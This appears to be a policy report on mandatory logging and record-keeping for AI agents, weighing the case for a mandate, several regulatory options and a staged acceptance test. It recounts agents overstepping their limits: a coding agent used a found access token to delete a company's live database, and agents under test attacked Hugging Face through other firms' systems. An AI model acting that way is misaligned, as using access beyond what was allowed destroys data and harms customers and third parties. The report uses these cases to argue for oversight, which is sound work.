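The freeze can come first, without a court's approval, because it discloses nothing. Using cheap storage does not justify missing these deadlines, since even Amazon's slowest archive returns data within about 12 hours, or up to 48 hours with the cheapest retrieval option.

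The last row would help A's accountant most. She could send C the invoice number and the time of the second payment, and ask for C's record of resending the invoice. C would not have to show her its dealings with other customers, and could black out the name of the employee its agent was acting for.

### What an authority needs to read the answer

Six months of core-field records from the firm in the example total 91.5 million. Reading one per second without a break would take a person almost three years. Searching them all by computer costs 46 cents, but the person running the search has to know what to look for.

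An authority therefore needs at least one analyst who can write such searches and one person who understands the business, such as a payments specialist. It also needs a secure place to keep the records, a description of the fields for each version of the harness, and a date for deleting its own copy. Small authorities could share a team. Hiring may still be hard, as it was for the US agencies that missed their logging deadlines.

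Requests should be narrow for practical as well as legal reasons. In this example, about 50 records share one task identifier, few enough for an analyst to read in an afternoon. If every firm exports the same core fields, the analyst can also reuse an earlier search.

An authority can test these arrangements with little effort by making a practice request. Once a year, it could pick a payment from a bank's records and ask the firm for the matching entry. If the firm takes three weeks to find the entry, or can't find it, the problem is worth fixing before a real incident.

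## Choosing the form of the rule

A practice request works only if the firm is required to keep the record and hand it over in a form an outsider can read. People disagree about whether the law should impose either duty. In early 2026, NIST asked for comments on securing agents, and more than 930 organisations and individuals replied, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed the 80 or so substantive replies and found that the most common request was to extend existing guidance instead of creating a new regime.

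### The case for a mandate

The case for a mandate holds only if poor records harm people who had no say in them, vendors will not add the missing fields on their own, and incidents cross company boundaries.

**Harm to outsiders.** On 24 April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. Another company, Railway, hosted the database. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists the rental firms among those harmed, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. The rental firms hadn't chosen the agent or its settings, so they couldn't have insisted on a better log.

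But bad records don't seem to have made this incident worse, because Railway soon published the command behind the deletion and recovered the data. The claim is stronger for harms the victim can't see, such as a hiring agent rejecting an applicant because it misread her CV.

An opponent could answer that outsiders need compensation more than logs. If deployers had to pay for whatever their agents did, the rental firms could claim without reading a log, and deployers would demand good records from vendors to recover the money. That is a good answer when the victim knows about the loss and the deployer can afford to pay. It doesn't help the applicant, who can't claim for a mistake she has no way of discovering.

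Vendors are adopting OpenTelemetry's conventions without a legal requirement, but the conventions have no field for permissions or approvals. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no built-in standard for tracing or logging, according to *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe). Developers also have poor incentives to share what they learn from incidents, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025).

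The best reason to doubt this claim is that industry groups already recommend much of what a mandate would require. BSA, which represents software companies, told NIST that businesses should have full visibility over their agents and keep a catalogue of the agents' permissions. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology and communications firms, wants systems to log agents' reasoning as well as their actions, which is more than the twelve core fields cover. Customers who follow this advice will ask vendors for better logs, but outsiders will also deal with the agents of firms that ignore it.

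**Incidents across firms.** The PocketOS agent found a Railway access token on a developer's computer and used it to request the deletion. Abdelwahab reproduces the request in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request contains the token and the storage volume's identifier, but nothing to show that an agent sent it. Railway's software treated it like a command from a person. An investigator would need the harness's log to find out what the agent had been trying to do.

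In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, and the attack also passed through other companies' systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used an unsecured program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as a base. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of other services directly, without naming them publicly.

A logging rule would not have made those agents label their requests, because they were already acting outside their limits. It could only have improved the records that OpenAI and the other companies kept. Two prominent incidents also don't show how often agents act this way.

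Supporters want different things from the law. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep full logs and give them to investigators on request. Two industry coalitions, whose comments Kotz summarises, ask for durable logging and clear attribution so that firms can reconstruct events and assign responsibility. Sharif's IETF draft describes the differences between vendors' formats as a defect and proposes a single format. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) drew on 23 experts and concluded that regulators need technical standards to achieve their aims. Most of these proposals would work with several encodings.

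### The case against a mandate

**The technology is changing.** TechNet, a technology industry lobby group, warned NIST that premature mandates could "freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best. There is evidence for this worry. Pustozerova and colleagues propose recording what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, how much autonomy it has, and which components trust each other. None of these is among the twelve core fields, and the researchers say that which items should be mandatory is still an open question. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that a variety of formats is useful for now because it prevents early agreement on a bad one, though the paper also calls interoperability crucial.

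TechNet offers aviation as a model, arguing that regulators there set outcomes instead of uniform designs. But the FAA prescribes what flight recorders must record and how accurately, though not how the data is encoded. Aviation therefore supports a list of required fields more than it supports having no list. A payment's recipient and amount will still matter when today's agents are obsolete. Fields for memory and autonomy can wait until investigators know what they need those fields to record.

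**An early choice can entrench one company's design.** Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that several companies are promoting their own way of identifying agents as the foundation for everyone else's. The company whose design becomes the standard would gain a lasting advantage. This is a good reason for a law to require an agent identifier without specifying whose system must issue it.

Even a voluntary standard could end up binding firms without any legislature having debated it. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use NIST's standards to judge negligence, agencies to copy them into contracts and insurers to build them into their criteria.

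**Compliance costs small firms a larger share of their revenue.** If every firm needs €40,000 of engineering and legal work to comply, the cost is 4% of annual revenue for a firm that brings in €1 million and 0.004% for one that brings in €1 billion. ACT, which represents app developers, was the only group in the review to raise this directly. It warned that guidance written for firms with enormous computing capacity could shut out small developers.

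The burden comes from changing software and proving compliance, not from storage, which costs the example firm about $10 a month for the core fields. A government can reduce this burden by placing the technical duty on harness makers, so that small deployers get the fields with the product, and by funding free code and a free compliance test.

**Nobody may read the records.** American hospitals have shown that a firm can keep a log for years without noticing that it shows an intruder. Pustozerova and colleagues also worry that the administrative burden of reporting could itself cause failures. But records can be useful without being read every day, as with flight recorders, which airlines keep mainly for rare accidents. A rule can require firms to keep the core fields and read them only when something goes wrong. For the most dangerous actions, it can also require an automatic comparison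 with a second writer's records.

Several other groups, including the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, told NIST that they wanted voluntary guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) also welcomes voluntary guidelines on behalf of leading AI developers. These groups' members would pay much of the cost of a mandate, so their position is not surprising, but the worry about early designs is still serious.

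### What AI can translate

AI has weakened the case for a single encoding. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events after the July attack. The agents reconstructed the timeline in hours, a task that would usually have taken people days. A model that can do this can also work out that `function_name` in one log means the same as `tool_name` in another.

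The same investigation shows that this approach can't supply information missing from the evidence. When Hugging Face published its account, it still didn't know which model had driven the attack, because nothing in its evidence identified the model. An AI translator can guess at a missing model version, invoice number or approval, but investigators couldn't treat that guess as evidence.

Translation also needs checking, because a translator could easily treat A's "false" and the bank's "true" as contradictory when both were correct. It is safer to have AI write a converter, which a person tests on sample records before running it on the rest. This is also cheaper. The example firm's 91.5 million records, at roughly 250 tokens each, contain about 23 billion tokens. Passing them all through a model would cost about $23,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, while an ordinary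 converter could process them for a few dollars.

An authority also can't assume that a commercial model will help. The hosted models that Hugging Face tried first refused the work because the log contained real attack commands, so the company had to run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Six options

| Option | Speed | Cost | Adaptability | Usefulness to an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
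| A format written into law | Slow, because drafters must settle every detail first | High, since every product must conform | Poor | High if the fields are right |
| Required fields, with a referenced standard | Moderate | Moderate | Good if a regulator can approve new versions | High |
| Export on request in a documented open format | Fast | Low, since firms convert only when asked | Good | Depends on what the firm recorded |
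| A general duty to log | Fast | Low, but firms must guess what is enough | Very good | Uncertain |
| Public purchasing conditions | Fast for new contracts | Falls on suppliers and, through prices, on taxpayers | Good | High for the government's own agents |
| No mandate | Immediate | No direct cost | Complete | Depends on vendors and their customers |

These ratings are judgements, since no country has tried all six for agents.

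**Required fields with a referenced standard** seems the best basis for a rule. The law would list the twelve items and their meanings, while the standard would supply their technical names and at least one encoding. Birkholz and colleagues show that a record's meaning can be kept separate from its encoding. Their draft defines one set of records and lets firms write them as JSON text or in a compact binary form. If OpenTelemetry renames a field again, the standard can change without a new law.

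The law must specify which version of the standard applies. A reference to a dated version will go out of date, but automatically accepting every new version would let a private committee change firms' legal duties without government approval. A regulator could instead approve each version after a short consultation and keep accepting the old one for, say, 18 months. The list of fields should also be free to read, unlike the drafts of the EU's logging standards.

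**An export duty** would be a good addition. A firm could store its records however it liked, as makers of truck logging devices can, but would have to produce a file that describes every field and that anyone can open without the vendor's software. This duty would be too weak on its own, because A's harness could export its log perfectly and still omit the invoice number.

Governments can start with **purchasing conditions**. CCIA opposes detailed rules but wants the US government to use its buying power to promote secure systems, so this option may meet less resistance than the others. A contract could require the vendor to turn on the core fields by default at no extra charge. Private customers would also benefit if the vendor sold everyone the same product. Purchasing conditions would not change A's agent, though, because A built its own.

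A general duty to log is better than nothing while the standard is unfinished. Governments have little reason to write a complete format into law, because its main advantage over required fields is a uniform encoding, which software can now produce easily.

### Which agents the rule should cover

The rule should apply to agents based on the actions they can take. A rule that listed particular models would treat Claude Opus 4.6 the same whether it was summarising a report or had the password to a database, and the list would be out of date within months.

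Supporters and opponents of regulation already agree on much of this. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents help with financial decisions or can use accounts to make purchases. CCIA would focus human oversight on consequential actions such as transfers of money and changes to systems, and leave out retrieving information and comparing documents. A workable list would include agents that can:

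- move money or enter into contracts
- send data outside the firm
- change permissions or destroy data
- control physical equipment that could injure someone
- decide, or effectively decide, whether a person gets a job, credit or a public service

The word "can" matters because an agent may have more access than its task requires. The PocketOS agent was supposed to be working on a test system, but the token it found gave access to everything in the account. A rule based on the agent's intended task would not have covered that agent. A firm could avoid the duty by removing its agent's access to such actions, which would itself be a good result.

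The list needs a lower limit to leave out trivial cases, such as an agent that can spend €20 a month on stationery. The limit should apply to the total an agent can spend in a period, so that a firm can't avoid the rule by splitting one large payment into small ones. People who use agents for private purposes should be exempt from keeping records, though the makers of their harnesses need not be exempt.

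Records of actions that take a long time to come to light need to be kept longer. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the EU's six-month minimum retention period may end before anyone notices an attack that builds gradually through an agent's memory.

### Who is responsible when several firms are involved

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, note that an agent's results often come from models, tools, memory, people and other agents working together, and call for clear boundaries of responsibility. For record-keeping, the boundaries can follow what each firm is able to observe:

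| Role | Double payment | PocketOS | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness maker | A | Cursor | Record the core fields by default and provide an export |
| Deployer | A | PocketOS | Keep the records, name a second writer and answer requests |
| Model host | B | The host of Claude Opus 4.6 | Return the exact model version with every reply |
| Service that carries out the action | The bank | Railway | Store the action identifier, under its contract with the deployer |

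C has the first two duties for its own agent if that agent is on the list. The deployer should be the single point of contact, so that an applicant or accountant doesn't have to work out who made the harness. If the harness can't record a required field, the deployer should be able to pass the penalty on to the harness's maker.

The rule shouldn't rely on the model host to keep conversations. Ezell and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic let approved customers sign agreements under which the host stores no data by default.

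The rule must also separate keeping a record from accepting blame for what it shows. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU aviation law makes incident reports compulsory but protects those who report. The law also requires identifying details to be removed. An authority could similarly punish a missing record more severely than one that reveals an honest mistake, because firms might otherwise discard logs on their lawyers' advice.

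### Phasing, testing and review

Some duties don't need to wait for a standard. This timetable is only a suggestion, but it puts the easier steps first:

| Time after adoption | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Deployers of covered agents turn on the logging they already have and keep the results |
| 6 months | New government contracts require the core fields |
| 12 months | Commercial harnesses record the core fields by default |
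| 24 months | Deployers answer export requests on time and compare records with a second writer |
| 36 months | Small deployers must do the same |

A government could start the 24-month duties earlier for a randomly chosen half of one sector, then compare how long the two halves take to resolve incidents. The US could have done this when it required logging devices in trucks, but it did not.

Open-source developers who give away a harness and sell no service around it should have no legal duty. Fining volunteers would mostly make them stop publishing. A company that uses or sells the software would take on the harness maker's duties, and a free library that writes the core fields would make those duties fairly easy to meet.

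Small firms should get more time to comply and simpler paperwork, but they should have to record the same fields as large firms, because an agent run by a five-person company can delete a database as thoroughly as one run by a bank.

Conformance tests have to check what records mean as well as whether fields are filled in. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how, when an agent uses a website, a log may record where on the page it clicked without recording that it pressed "approve". Such an entry has an action, a time and a target, so it would pass an automatic check, but an investigator couldn't tell from it what the click did.

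A public test could make each harness carry out a successful payment, a refused one, a timeout, an automatic retry and a handover to another agent, then compare the exported records with what happened. Makers could run it on every release. The authority should also buy products anonymously and run unpublished versions of the test on them, because a maker could write software that recognises the official test and behaves differently during it, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend graded certification like that in aviation and car safety. Makers could then test ordinary harnesses themselves, while an independent laboratory tested those that control dangerous equipment or very large payments.

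**International recognition** of test results would spare vendors from repeating the tests in every country. Governments could accept each other's results for the core fields while keeping their own rules on retention, privacy and access. ISO and CEN, the European standards body, already avoid duplicate work under the Vienna Agreement, which Smith dates to 1991. NIST wants American leadership in international standards bodies, so the US is also likely to take part.

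Regulators and standards bodies have converged less than some accounts suggest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as converging on automatic, tamper-evident records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. That description fits the draft standards better than the laws, since Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention tamper evidence.

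Scheduled reviews should be able to change or end the rule. The regulator could review the required fields every two years, with a faster procedure for adding one after a serious incident. The whole rule could expire after six years unless the legislature renews it. Each review should remove fields that no investigator has used, or the list will only grow.

### An acceptance test

Before requiring any standard, a government should test whether one would help. It could stage one incident involving three vendors' products, ask each vendor for its records, and time how long an outsider takes to combine them.

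The double payment would make a good script. One vendor's agent would make purchases, another's would send invoices, and a third vendor's software would receive the payments. The organisers would add complications, such as a genuine second payment for the same amount, an automatic retry, and a deletion by a route that bypasses the harness. They would record everything independently so they would know the right answers.

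The organisers should buy the products as ordinary customers and keep the default settings. Each vendor would then have three working days to supply the records and a description of the fields. Two teams of analysts who hadn't seen the script would work separately. They could use any AI tools they liked but would get no help from the vendors.

The organisers would measure two things:

1. The time the analysts take to produce a correct joint timeline, counted from when they have all the records.
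2. The number of questions left unanswered. With 20 actions and the seven questions behind the core fields, there would be 140 answers to check.

A question answered with "The records do not show this" should count as unanswered, but a confident wrong answer is worse and should be counted separately. Zhao and colleagues outline a similar trial, which they have not run. They would delete fields or whole records from a complete set, then count correct verdicts, correct admissions that the evidence is insufficient, and false findings of a violation, and measure the time per check. Making the same deletions in the staged incident's records would show which of the twelve fields are worth requiring.

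A reasonable pass mark might be a joint timeline within one working day of receiving the records, at least 133 of the 140 answers correct (95%), and no wrong answers about who received money or who gave permission. The result with default settings would also help to choose between the options:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Fast timeline, nearly every question answered | Vendors already record enough, so a duty to keep and share the records may do |
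| Slow timeline, nearly every question answered | The formats or their descriptions are the problem, so an export duty may do |
| Fast timeline, many questions unanswered | The law needs to require fields |
| Many confident wrong answers | The fields need clearer meanings, or the records need checking against a second writer |

The organisers should then repeat the exercise with the proposed fields turned on, using a new incident and new analysts. If the results hardly improve, the standard isn't ready. Three vendors are too few to represent the market, and one script can't cover hiring or physical equipment, so each sector would need its own version. Even so, a few weeks of testing would cost far less than finding the same faults after thousands of firms had changed their software.

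### Early signs of failure

A rule can fail while every firm appears to comply with it. An authority should start collecting these figures in the first year:

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| `unknown` or `withheld` becomes more common in fields that a firm should be able to fill | Firms are avoiding disclosure, or the field is impractical | Inspect a sample, then enforce the field or drop it |
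| Many actions appear under one general name, such as `run_command` | Harnesses are hiding different actions behind one tool | Require the arguments that show what the command did |
| Firms miss deadlines for practice requests | Nobody has tested the export | Repeat the request and publish the results |
| A firm never reports a mismatch with its second writer | It isn't comparing the records, or one was copied from the other | Compare a sample independently |
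| Small vendors leave the market, or most firms depend on one company's converter | Compliance costs too much | Improve the free code and simplify the test |
| Investigators keep asking for the same item outside the core | The list is out of date | Use the faster procedure to add it |
| The authority makes almost no requests | It lacks staff, or the records aren't useful | Hire analysts, or narrow the duty at the next review |

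Some of these figures need a baseline, so before the rule takes effect the authority should measure how long firms take to answer requests and how many incidents remain unexplained.
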